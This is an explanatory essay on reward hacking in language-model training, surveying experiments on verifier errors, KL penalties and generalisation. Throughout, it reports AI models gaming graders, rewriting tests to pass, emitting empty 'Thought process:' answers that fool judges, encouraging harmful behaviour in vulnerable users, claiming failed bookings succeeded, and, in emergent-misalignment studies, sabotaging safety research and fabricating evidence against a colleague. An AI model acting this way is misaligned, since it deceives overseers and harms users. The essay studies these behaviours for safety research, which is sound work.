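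Frequency matters because training can reinforce only what the model already does. If a phrase is common from the start, answers containing it receive undeserved rewards in many groups. If it is rare, few such answers are rewarded, while correct answers without it are rewarded all the time. A rare phrase that tends to come with wrong answers disappears as the model improves, while one that tends to come with correct answers spreads along with them. The starting share, meaning how often the model shows the exploitable behaviour before training, is therefore as important as the mistake itself. When Egashira and colleagues began with a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions, it never wrote "python", and training went as if the verifier were perfect.

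These results cover only phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of answers at the start, so even the "rare" ones occurred about once in 20 answers. The experiment cannot show what happens to a trick that appears once in 10,000 answers. The conditional advantage also describes the model before training, and it may change during training.

Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using 40 stock reasoning phrases, such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 70.21%, almost as high as with correct rewards, and then declined because the model began revisiting its reasoning so often that it ran out of space before giving an answer, even when it had already found the right one. The phrases accompanied good reasoning until the model produced too many of them.

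### A lower error rate that did more harm

A verifier with a lower initial error rate can lead to worse training. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses and halved its range, so that it accepted wrong answers only if they were slightly too high or, in another version, only if they were slightly too low. The new verifier made strictly fewer mistakes on any given set of answers, so its false-positive rate started lower. Training still went worse, especially for OLMo, and the false-positive rate again rose close to 100%.

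They argue that a one-sided range pushes the model toward overestimating or underestimating. Similarly, an unsteady archer should aim at the centre if judges give full marks for any arrow near the bullseye, but does better by aiming left if they are lenient only about arrows that land to the left.

Other systematic errors were hard to exploit. In one test, the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, but the models had difficulty controlling length that precisely. In most of these runs, the false-positive rate stayed below 30% and learning was only delayed. Wider ranges were easier to hit, as were ranges near 300 tokens, about the length of the model's normal answers. Gupta and Joshi therefore call a systematic false positive exploitable only if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

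The main pattern was the same with three random starting points, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. However, Egashira and colleagues had designed all the errors.

### Mistakes that nobody planted

Verifiers differ in the mistakes they make. Gupta and Joshi report measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. An AI model acting as a judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50. If the errors were random, a model could learn from either verifier. But a model could exploit the judge if it found out what makes the judge accept wrong answers.

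*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that exploited its judge's mistakes. Its rewards came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was given the question and the reference answer and decided whether the model's response matched. During training, the responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only stock openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of outputs became "Thought Process:".

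Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses of this kind, including a blank space and a single colon, to several judges on five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 66.8% of the time on average, Llama-3-70B 80.6%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 14.6% and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. A Qwen judge with a tenth as many parameters as the 72B model accepted them only 12.6% of the time, so a bigger judge was not necessarily safer.

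An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was right 94.3% of the time on VerifyBench, a public test for verifiers. Test sets for judges consist mostly of genuine attempts at an answer, so they rarely include responses like a bare "Solution". Zhao and colleagues trained two new judges on 20,000 additional examples, each of which was the first sentence of a solution, labeled "wrong". Those judges accepted less than 1% of the empty responses on average, including kinds not in their training data.

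Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a much milder result with program tests. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass all three. MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 tasks using the original tests, and a second copy on the same tasks using only the extra tests. Each version had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang registered the main comparisons in advance, which prevents choosing a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

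The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points without a matching gain in skill. On new tasks, the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 points better, and the difference was unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives that had earned a reward and found that about 48% really were wrong programs. The strict tests had rejected most of the others without exposing a real bug.

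The model did not learn to produce more of these mistakes. False positives were at their long-run level from the first steps, and Zhang found no growth after doubling training to 800 steps. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang concluded that training had probably selected errors the model was already making, though this part of the analysis was exploratory. False positives were flat in one of two other model families and declined in the other.

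The difference is probably due to how widely each trick worked. "Thought process:" fooled the judge on almost any question, so every success reinforced the same behaviour, but a wrong program that passes three tests on one task is usually useless on the next. The wrong programs also looked like real attempts to solve the task. If the model could not distinguish them from correct programs, they added nothing to Δ. A more capable model might predict which inputs the tests use and write code that works only for those. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

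Gupta and Joshi draw a similar conclusion from a wider survey of 58 studies. The outcome of training depended more on whether a model could exploit an error than on how often the error occurred. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while false positives that a model could trigger led to plateaus or collapse. Gupta and Joshi take the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so their survey is not entirely independent support for that work. But they apply the distinction to many verifiers whose errors were not introduced deliberately.

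### From verifiers to people

Nearly all of this evidence comes from automatic verifiers, and most of it from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi left out most research on reward models trained on human preferences. Applying the findings to human raters requires inferring that people's mistakes resemble systematic errors.

There are good reasons to expect this beyond the limits on what raters can see. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's views. A model can easily produce such a response by agreeing with the user.

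Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a less familiar source of systematic error, raters' condition while they work. Someone who has spent weeks reading distressing material may judge a reassuring reply differently from someone who has not. Raters often share employers, workloads and deadlines, so their judgements could all shift the same way. Such a shift would not cancel out in a large dataset, as the effects of unrelated moods would tend to.

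Suppose, with invented numbers, that two replies are equally good but one opens with warm reassurance. Rested raters choose each reply half the time, while strained raters choose the warm one 70% of the time. If strained raters provide 40% of the comparisons, the warm reply wins 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58% of them. A reward model that fits this preference gives the warm reply about 0.32 extra points, the lead that corresponds to a 58% chance of winning. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions would only make the 58% estimate more precise. The policy would then earn those points whenever it opened with reassurance, regardless of the rest of the reply.

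Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with less about people who compare chatbot replies. They explain how shared errors could remain after ratings are averaged, but they do not establish that rater strain has affected any real model.

In a setting closer to ordinary human feedback, Lv and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators had judged pairs of responses to open-ended questions. The best reward model agreed with the annotators 85% of the time. In head-to-head comparisons, a language model trained with it had a net lead of only 4% over one trained with a 75% accurate reward model, and 25% over one trained with a 65% accurate reward model. This suggests that natural errors in a reward model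 can also be fairly harmless up to a point. But the training lasted only 200 steps, and accuracy was measured against the annotators' judgements, so a reward model that reproduced a mistake the annotators shared would be counted as correct.

Human inconsistency may offer some protection. A rater who falls for a trick one day may notice it the next, which makes the rater less predictable than a verifier that always accepts "python". Egashira and colleagues tested a version of this by making their triggers work only some of the time. When "python" got a wrong answer accepted 80% of the time, the models learned much more slowly, but their accuracy no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, a wrong answer containing the word received half the reward of a correct answer on average. The models no longer exploited it, and they learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

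## Whether a small advantage is enough to change behaviour

In the accept-or-reject example, the rater-satisfying strategy earns 0.02 more reward per task than the task strategy. If nothing else in training counteracts this advantage, the model eventually switches to the rater-satisfying strategy. But if training also penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, the advantage may have almost no effect.

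### Training without resistance

Suppose that before training, a model follows the rater-satisfying strategy on 1 attempt in 1,000. The odds of that strategy are then 1 to 999. In the simplest description of reinforcement learning, the odds grow like money at compound interest:

odds after time t = starting odds × e^(η × Δ × t)

where η is the learning rate. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises by ηΔ in each unit of time. The two strategies become equally common once the odds have grown 999-fold, and the natural logarithm of 999 is about 6.9, so

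time until half of all attempts are rater-satisfying ≈ 6.9 / (η × Δ)

With Δ = 0.02, the time to switch is about 345/η. If better raters cut Δ to 0.0002, it rises to about 34,500/η. The smaller advantage delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, just as a savings account with a slightly higher interest rate eventually overtakes one that opened with 999 times as much money.

The change would be hard to see for most of that time. The share would be 1% a third of the way through and 9% after two-thirds. Starting from one attempt in a million would only double the time.

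Real training may be much slower for rare behaviour. In the equation that Rad and colleagues derived for GRPO, behaviour that the model seldom tries also gets a weaker push, because training has few examples of it to reward. An equation of that form reaches the same end point, but it takes about 1,013/(ηΔ) to go from 1 in 1,000 to half, nearly 150 times as long as it would without the weaker push. About nine-tenths of that time passes before the share reaches 1%.

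Developers stop training at some point, though, and rewards vary from one attempt to the next. In the example, raters accept 88.7% of honest attempts and 90.7% of rater-satisfying ones. That gap would reach twice its standard error, a common test for telling a real difference from chance, after about 1,850 attempts with each strategy. A gap of 0.0001 with similar variation would take more than 70 million. So random variation can hide a very small advantage, as long as the model cannot distinguish the tasks that produce it from other tasks.

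### A charge for changing

The usual penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the rater-satisfying share starts at x₀ and is now x, the divergence is

KL = x × ln(x / x₀) + (1 − x) × ln((1 − x) / (1 − x₀))

Training then maximises xΔ − β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Each further increase in the share costs more than the last. Growth stops when the extra cost equals the extra reward, which happens when

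β × (log-odds now − log-odds at the start) = Δ

Rearranging gives the final mix of the two strategies:

final odds = starting odds × e^(Δ/β)

The table shows the result for a starting share of 1 in 1,000 and β = 0.01.

| Reward advantage Δ | Final rater-satisfying share |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 13% |
| 0.069 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 96% |
| 0.18 | 99.998% |

An advantage of 0.02 multiplies the odds of the rater-satisfying strategy by about 7.4, which still leaves its share below 1%, and longer training would not raise it. On this account, accurate raters can keep the advantage too small to matter. But the share can rise abruptly, and doubling Δ from 0.05 to 0.10 takes the model from using the strategy occasionally to using it almost always.

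The result also depends heavily on β. At β = 0.001, an advantage of 0.0069 is enough for even odds, and an advantage of 0.02 produces an almost complete switch. With no penalty, the earlier formula applies.

Developers cannot just raise β until the problem disappears, because the penalty applies to good changes as well. An honest technique that also started at 1 in 1,000 and raised the average reward by 0.02 would stop at 0.7% too. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which compares ways of combining automatic rewards with human demonstrations, reports that a stronger KL penalty kept the model closer to human behaviour but limited its gains in reward. Removing the penalty allowed larger gains but moved the model further from human behaviour. The penalty can also preserve bad behaviour. Gupta and Joshi note that under a KL penalty, Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts that training settles on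 a mixture of good and bad answers, even when the verifier's errors are random.

### The gain in the cases where raters err

The 0.02 difference is an average over all tasks. All of it comes from the 10% of tasks that the model fails, where disguising the failure raises the chance of acceptance from 5% to 25%, a gain of 0.20.

A model that recognises its failures can change what it does with them and leave everything else alone. The KL penalty then applies only to those tasks as well. Averaged over all tasks, the reward gained and the penalty paid both shrink to a tenth, so their ratio stays the same as on the failed tasks:

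final odds on failed tasks = starting odds × e^(0.20/0.01)

The last factor is about 485 million. The same penalty that held the share at 0.7% now lets the model disguise almost every failure.

The difference is even larger for the single exploitable task in 10,000 that optimists and pessimists argue about. If the model gains one point by gaming that task but cannot tell it from the others, the average advantage is 0.0001, which raises the odds of gaming by 1%. If the model can tell them apart, the exponent is 1/0.01, or 100, and no plausible starting share would keep the model honest on that task.

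Rarity still slows learning, but it does not lower the end point. Without a penalty, the log-odds on failed tasks rise only when a failure comes up, so they rise at an average rate of 0.1 × 0.20 × η = 0.02η, the same as in the original calculation. For the one task in 10,000, reaching even odds would take about 69,000/η, which may be longer than anyone trains.

Recognising failures also makes the gain easier to detect. With about 24 failures presented each way, the gap between 5% and 25% would be twice its standard error. A model that fails one task in ten would produce those 48 failures in about 480 tasks, whereas detecting the gain in the average over all tasks would take about 3,700.

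A model "recognises" a case if its behaviour depends on some feature that tends to accompany the raters' mistakes. It doesn't need to understand the raters. If the feature is unreliable, the gain is smaller. Suppose flattery gains 0.2 points with vain raters and loses 0.3 with the rest. It raises the model's average score only if the model is right more than 60% of the time when it guesses that a rater is vain. Cotra expects a capable model to make such guesses. In her *Appendices*, she writes that Alex could infer from cues what kind of person will probably evaluate an episode, including their politics and level of knowledge. She grants that Alex might often behave less manipulatively if the developers kept it uncertain.

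### Chatbots that singled out vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when only a few people reward bad behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on ratings from simulated users, most of whom were played by another copy of the same model. In one setting, the simulated users described a problem, such as a gambling habit or a temptation to take drugs, and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

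The chatbot had been through safety training and at first almost never encouraged harmful behaviour. It learned to do so within a few rounds when every simulated user rated such encouragement highly.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful replies. A background note described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and still gave suitable advice to the other 98%. To illustrate this, the researchers gave the trained chatbot the same message with two different notes. In the message, a restaurant owner named Mateo asked for help after shouting at his sous-chef and snapping at his wife. The chatbot offered to explore the causes of his anger when the note said he was receptive to feedback about it, but told him to shout more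 often when the note said he thought the chatbot infallible.

Gameable users accounted for only 2% of conversations, so the average gain from manipulation across all users was one-fiftieth of the gain from a gameable user. The chatbot's behaviour still followed the gain from gameable users rather than the average. The rule for selecting training examples may also have kept the rarity of these users from slowing the change much. If their conversations were among the highest rated, they could have supplied up to a third of the examples the chatbot learned to imitate.

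In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable and the clues varied. The chatbot learned quickly even when the only clue was arbitrary, such as a preference for red over blue. It had more difficulty when the clues were subtle differences in wording or in how the user replied during the conversation. With these subtler clues, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. Williams and colleagues note that these figures would probably change with the proportion of gameable users, because a chatbot that is unsure whether someone is gameable has to go by how common such users are. If only 2% were gameable, behaving harmfully towards someone it was unsure about would usually fail.

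The simulated gameable users consistently rewarded only support for their harmful plans. Real people are less consistent, so the experiment shows how training responds to a concentrated gain but not how often such gains arise. Paid raters are also harder to target than users. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the individual annotator, so it can exploit only weaknesses common among annotators. But it can still recognise a kind of task, such as one it has failed.

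A developer might easily have missed the change, because training with 2% gameable users left the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity the same as before.

### How much the size of the gain matters

GRPO, which compares a model's answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so an unusual success counts for a lot. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem and the verifier accepts one. The average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The accepted attempt gets a normalised advantage of

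(1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ 3.9

On an easy problem where the verifier accepts 15 attempts out of 16, each accepted answer gets only about 0.26. A single successful bluff on a hard problem therefore counts as much as 15 correct answers to an easy one.

Normalisation can also hide the size of a gain. If the one success had earned 0.01 points while the others earned nothing, the average and the standard deviation would both have been 100 times smaller, and the normalised advantage would still have been about 3.9. Normalisation magnifies a small gain this much only when the rewards don't otherwise differ. If differences in quality already give the group's rewards a standard deviation of two points, an extra 0.06 points adds only about 0.03 to the normalised advantage. Gupta and Joshi describe Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation.

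Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, varied the size of a gain directly. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on tasks with no single right answer. One AI judge scored the quality of each answer, and a second added a bonus, normally 0.5 points, when it detected a particular feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers tested each one on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, for eight combinations in total.

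The model learned to exploit six of the eight biases. Exploitation began at step 68 for blessings in health answers and as late as step 478 for self-praise in the instruction-following tasks. The model never learned to use blessings in the instruction-following tasks or the special format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those settings for the model to discover them in the time available. All eight biases offered the same bonus, so its size cannot explain these differences.

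Wang and colleagues then repeated some runs with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. Larger bonuses made exploitation start earlier, but it then spread at almost the same speed. When they repeated one run with the format bonus, the feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers at every bonus size. The compound-growth formula predicts that this would take less than a third as long with the largest bonus as with the smallest. Normalisation may account for some of this difference. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of the format, which the untrained model used successfully 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

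In some runs, the biases made the model perform worse. On a test of health answers, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. But even a bonus of 0.3 is far larger than an advantage of 0.02, so these experiments do not show whether a model would learn to exploit a very small one.

### What else could hold a model in place

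Optimists can accept this arithmetic and still expect honest behaviour to last. They argue, in part, that a model pretrained on human text and then trained on examples of good answers mostly attempts the task it is given. If it rarely tries to fool raters, reinforcement learning has few such attempts to reinforce.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that even a very large reward advantage does not always change a model's behaviour. They trained eight models on a number puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model received one file with the puzzle and another with the program that tests the answer, and could change both. A model could therefore get full reward on any puzzle by rewriting the test so that it always passed. This would greatly increase the reward of any model that failed many puzzles, but six of the eight models did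 not learn to do it and got better at the puzzles instead. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that most ready-made models have no strong inclination to cheat and can still benefit from an imperfect reward.

A small number of cheating examples was enough to remove the protection in some models. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these cheated by rewriting the test, which also counted as a pass. After training on these solutions, the six models that had resisted cheating still hardly ever cheated. But during the reinforcement learning that followed, cheating by Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to peaks of between 80% and 90%. Gupta and Joshi count these as the two models out of six that began to hack. Two smaller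 models cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never did.

In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 solutions each and varied the share of cheats. The cheating rate climbed later with 5% cheats than with 10% or 20%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% in every case, so its starting behaviour affected only the timing, as in training without a KL penalty. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with 5% cheats and at roughly 45% to 52% with more, which looks more like the effect of a KL penalty, though training might also have ended before the 5% run caught up.

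Optimists also expect honest habits learned early to persist after raters can no longer catch deceit. Early events do seem to matter. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which ten training runs used the same judge and differed only in their random starting points. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The same reward advantage was available in every run, so chance must have determined which runs found it.

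Early failure does not reliably teach models to be honest, however. In an experiment by Wu and Tang, also described by Gupta and Joshi, models could overwrite the program that evaluated them. Their first attempts failed and they returned to the task, but they later tried again and succeeded. This happened most readily when honest work earned little reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating 99.9% of the time. Cotra worries about the reverse order, in which a cheat works before people discover it. She argues in her *Appendices* that a successful attempt immediately strengthens whatever led to it, and that later punishment may not be enough to undo this.

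Honesty might also be simpler to learn. "Do the task" is one rule that covers every case, while exploiting raters means recognising when they can be exploited and knowing a trick for each occasion. The slow spread of the difficult format in Wang and colleagues' experiment fits this view, but the chatbot that sorted users by their favourite colour learned an extra rule easily, which does not fit. Cotra thinks that simplicity may even favour gaming when the tasks are very varied, because a model cannot memorise a suitable habit for each unusual situation and may do better by working out how to get the most reward.

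Williams and colleagues found that mixing safety data into each round of training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even though in some cases it made up 75% of the training examples. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the examples to imitate worked better in some settings. A booking assistant trained without this filter learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. One trained with the filter did not learn that lie, but learned to talk users out of making the booking, a less effective tactic that still earned it better feedback.

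### Cotra's reply

Cotra's main reply is that all these hopes depend on training falling short of the highest reward in a convenient way. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers, generally moves the model toward whatever earns more reward. She writes in her *Appendices* that expecting a powerful model not to play the training game means claiming to understand a particular way in which gradient descent is consistently suboptimal. She would want to see researchers predict such failures correctly many times before relying on one.

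She gives an example of evidence that would persuade her. Researchers would first show that a model can recognise the colour red, then reward it for approaching red objects. They would correctly predict in advance that it would approach purple objects instead, because that behaviour is more natural for gradient descent to produce. Repeated successes like this in different areas would change her mind. She expects most people, including optimists, to think such results very hard to produce.

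The evidence above partly meets this demand. KL penalties, short training runs and low starting shares all keep a model from reaching the highest reward, and researchers can say that they keep it closer to what it did before. Wang and colleagues also found a pattern in when biases take hold. They measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise, which tended to accompany worse answers, took more than 450 steps to spread on both sets of tasks, while the blessings and the favoured words, which showed little association either way, took 116 steps or fewer. Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage describes a similar relationship. But Wang and colleagues had only six cases and described the pattern after seeing the results.

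This inertia favours honesty only if the model was honest at the start, and a few bad examples were enough to change that for two of Khalifa and colleagues' models. The inertia may also weaken as models improve. A small model has to find a trick by chance before training can reinforce it, whereas a model that understands its raters could work the trick out, which would amount to a much higher starting share. Cotra doubts that experiments on small models can settle the question. She compares them to aliens experimenting on mice to learn whether approaching humans will conquer the aliens, though she thinks small models are considerably more promising than the mice. If she is right, pessimists can also infer less from small models that cheated.

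### Judge accuracy as a threshold

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how accurate a judge has to be before training on its verdicts is safe. It tested AI judges on 1,000 questions, each paired with one correct and one incorrect answer that at least two people had checked. Gupta and Joshi report that when the judges supplied the reward in training, those with an accuracy of 81% or lower left a model worse than before training, while those with an accuracy of at least 92% improved it.

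The test contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so Youden's index, J, equals twice the accuracy minus 1. An accuracy of 81% gives a J of 0.62, and 92% gives 0.84. If the errors were random, a J of 0.62 should have slowed learning without reversing it. The model got worse, which suggests that it found errors it could exploit, but training can also fail for other reasons, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B at a J of 0.4.

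A judge's accuracy also depends on which answers it evaluates. Yan and colleagues assembled a harder test from answers on which five strong models disagreed. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 93.15% of the time on the ordinary test and 72.6% on the harder one.

A score above 92% on the ordinary test does not guarantee safety. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the judge that kept accepting "Thought process:" scored that high.

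## Whether exploiting some mistakes spreads to other tasks

A model that starts to exploit its raters' mistakes may be learning any of three things. The mildest is local gaming, in which the model uses a trick only in the kind of case where the trick has earned reward. For example, a model that writes travel plans might invent train connections for difficult trips and do everything else honestly. The second is a general habit of working out what will score well and producing that. If someone asked a model with this habit for a company budget, a kind of work it had never done in training, it would look for figures that nobody was likely to check. The third is a motive to get high scores, or something that high scores bring. A model with this motive might use quite different means, such as altering the record of its scores.

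The reward advantage, Δ, is directly relevant only to local gaming. It is an average over the training tasks, where a model that has memorised a trick for each exploitable mistake gets as much reward as one that habitually looks for tricks. The two models behave differently only on tasks outside training, so researchers have to use those tasks to tell them apart.

Cotra's argument depends on a model learning at least the general habit. She expects small manipulations during training, but she worries more about how the strategy behind them would carry over once Magma put hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex to work outside the laboratory. She expects research to move too fast for people to follow, so they would have to base rewards on crude signs such as rising profits. The surest way to get a high reward would then be to take permanent control of the rewards. A general habit might lead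 a model to do that, though a fixed set of tricks for pleasing raters would not. Cotra argues that most motives Alex could have would push it the same way, whether or not it cared about reward.

### Errors that training never rewarded

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested for a general habit of exploiting errors by keeping some exploitable errors out of a model's training. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving extra points to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, or marking down health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. An AI model wrote 522,670 documents about a fictional Oxford study that had discovered these errors. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on the documents, which made clear that users disliked the behaviour the reward models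 overrated.

Next they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first by imitating examples and then through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those errors. The five held-out errors included preferences for compliments to the user in Chinese-language replies and for poems that end with extra verses about the poem itself. The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had the opportunity.

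| Stage of training | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

*Source: Marks and colleagues.*

The rates start above zero because a model puts chocolate in some recipes anyway. Exploitation of the held-out errors rose by 28 points, twice the rise for the errors the model had practised exploiting.

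Another test used errors that appeared nowhere in the documents. The model read several news articles, including one that reported a preference, such as reward models favouring the word "riveting". It then answered a question about a different article. After training, the model adopted the preferred feature more often when the article attributed the preference to reward models than when it attributed the same preference to mathematicians or academic reviewers.

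These results suggest a general habit, which Marks and colleagues call an objective. They define an objective as behaviour consistent with pursuing some goal across many settings, including new ones. This definition leaves open whether the model has a motive in any stronger sense.

However, the model could exploit the held-out errors only because the researchers had taught it about them. When they repeated the training without the documents, exploitation of those errors rose only from 17% to 20%. Practice on 47 errors had taught the model to act on what it already knew about the other five, rather than to discover them. A model in ordinary training might pick up similar knowledge from published research on reward models, but the experiment does not show how much it would learn that way.

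The training design also made exploiting errors unusually easy to learn. The examples for imitation came from a model told to maximise its reward-model score. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained was rewarded for exploiting errors and penalised for discussing them, and the quality of its answers did not affect its reward. The imitation stage was not essential, since held-out exploitation also rose without it.

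Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, found the same kind of spread in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, after training it on the same documents. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the higher-scoring one. Exploitation again rose on the errors they had held out. It did not spread to those errors when the model was trained only to imitate high-scoring responses, so the training method seems to matter as well as the content.

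In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues also found one pattern of activity inside the network that appeared both when the model exploited quite different errors and when it read the documents about them. This hints at a shared mechanism, which would explain why practice exploiting one error encourages the model to exploit others. But the pattern also responded to chemistry and other technical text, so its meaning is uncertain.

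### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Exploitation might also spread to bad behaviour that earns no reward. Researchers call broad misconduct that follows narrow training "emergent misalignment". Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025 by training models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects.

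In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how developers assign it. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Models learned about ways to cheat on programming tests, either from synthetic documents or from their instructions, and then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic uses to train its products. In evaluations unrelated to those tasks, the models that had begun cheating also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims.

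Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four openly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They used programming problems so hard that a strong model solved only about 5% of them, and left open three ways to cheat, including ending the program before the tests ran. Cheating appeared consistently, but wider misconduct did not.

Most of the misconduct came from two scenarios. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns from emails that its firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking securities rules. One copy of Olmo-7B that had learned to cheat invented evidence against a colleague in 65% of trials. A second copy, trained the same way from a different random starting point, did so in 39%. Yet the first copy gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the questions that Betley and colleagues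 had used. In the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, misconduct rose little in one version of the experiment and fell in another.

### The same cheat under different instructions

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail, and its instructions described some ways to cheat. The model learned to cheat almost every time. Its misconduct in unrelated scenarios rose as it learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat.

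They then repeated the training with an extra line in the instructions, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still learned to cheat, but afterwards they misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported the same result for this technique, which researchers call inoculation prompting. Similarly, someone who practises bluffing at poker, where the rules allow it, has little reason to become less honest with friends.

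Both groups of models faced the same tests and could earn the same reward by cheating, so Δ was the same for both. Only one group became broadly misaligned, so the size of the advantage alone does not determine how far gaming spreads.

Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation. The worst misconduct in the two scenarios came from models whose instructions permitted cheating. But the researchers had only one run for each wording, and there was little misconduct to prevent. They agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide margins of error made this part of their results hard to interpret.

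Before the model learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny also tried to change its view of cheating by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. Once it had learned to cheat, however, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The documents had already raised one part of the measure before any cheating, but the difference remained when the researchers left that part out.

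They suggest that the model had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, and that the documents strengthened this association instead of breaking it. A further experiment fits this explanation. It used documents that described cheating models as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. A model trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions after it learned to cheat. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone.

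The behavior that spreads from a successful exploit may depend on what the model already associates with that exploit. Jose and Stastny tested only one model and one set of tasks, and they do not claim to have identified the mechanism. If they are right, an exploit that looks like ordinary politeness might spread differently from one that looks like fraud, even if both get the same reward.

### Exploitation that stayed narrow

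Other models have learned to cheat extensively without behaving worse in general. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of programming tasks with exploitable scoring. They didn't tell the models about any cheats or train them on documents describing cheats. The models found many by themselves, including overwriting tests, copying expected answers and precomputing results before a timer started. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote something like "let's cheat" before cheating.

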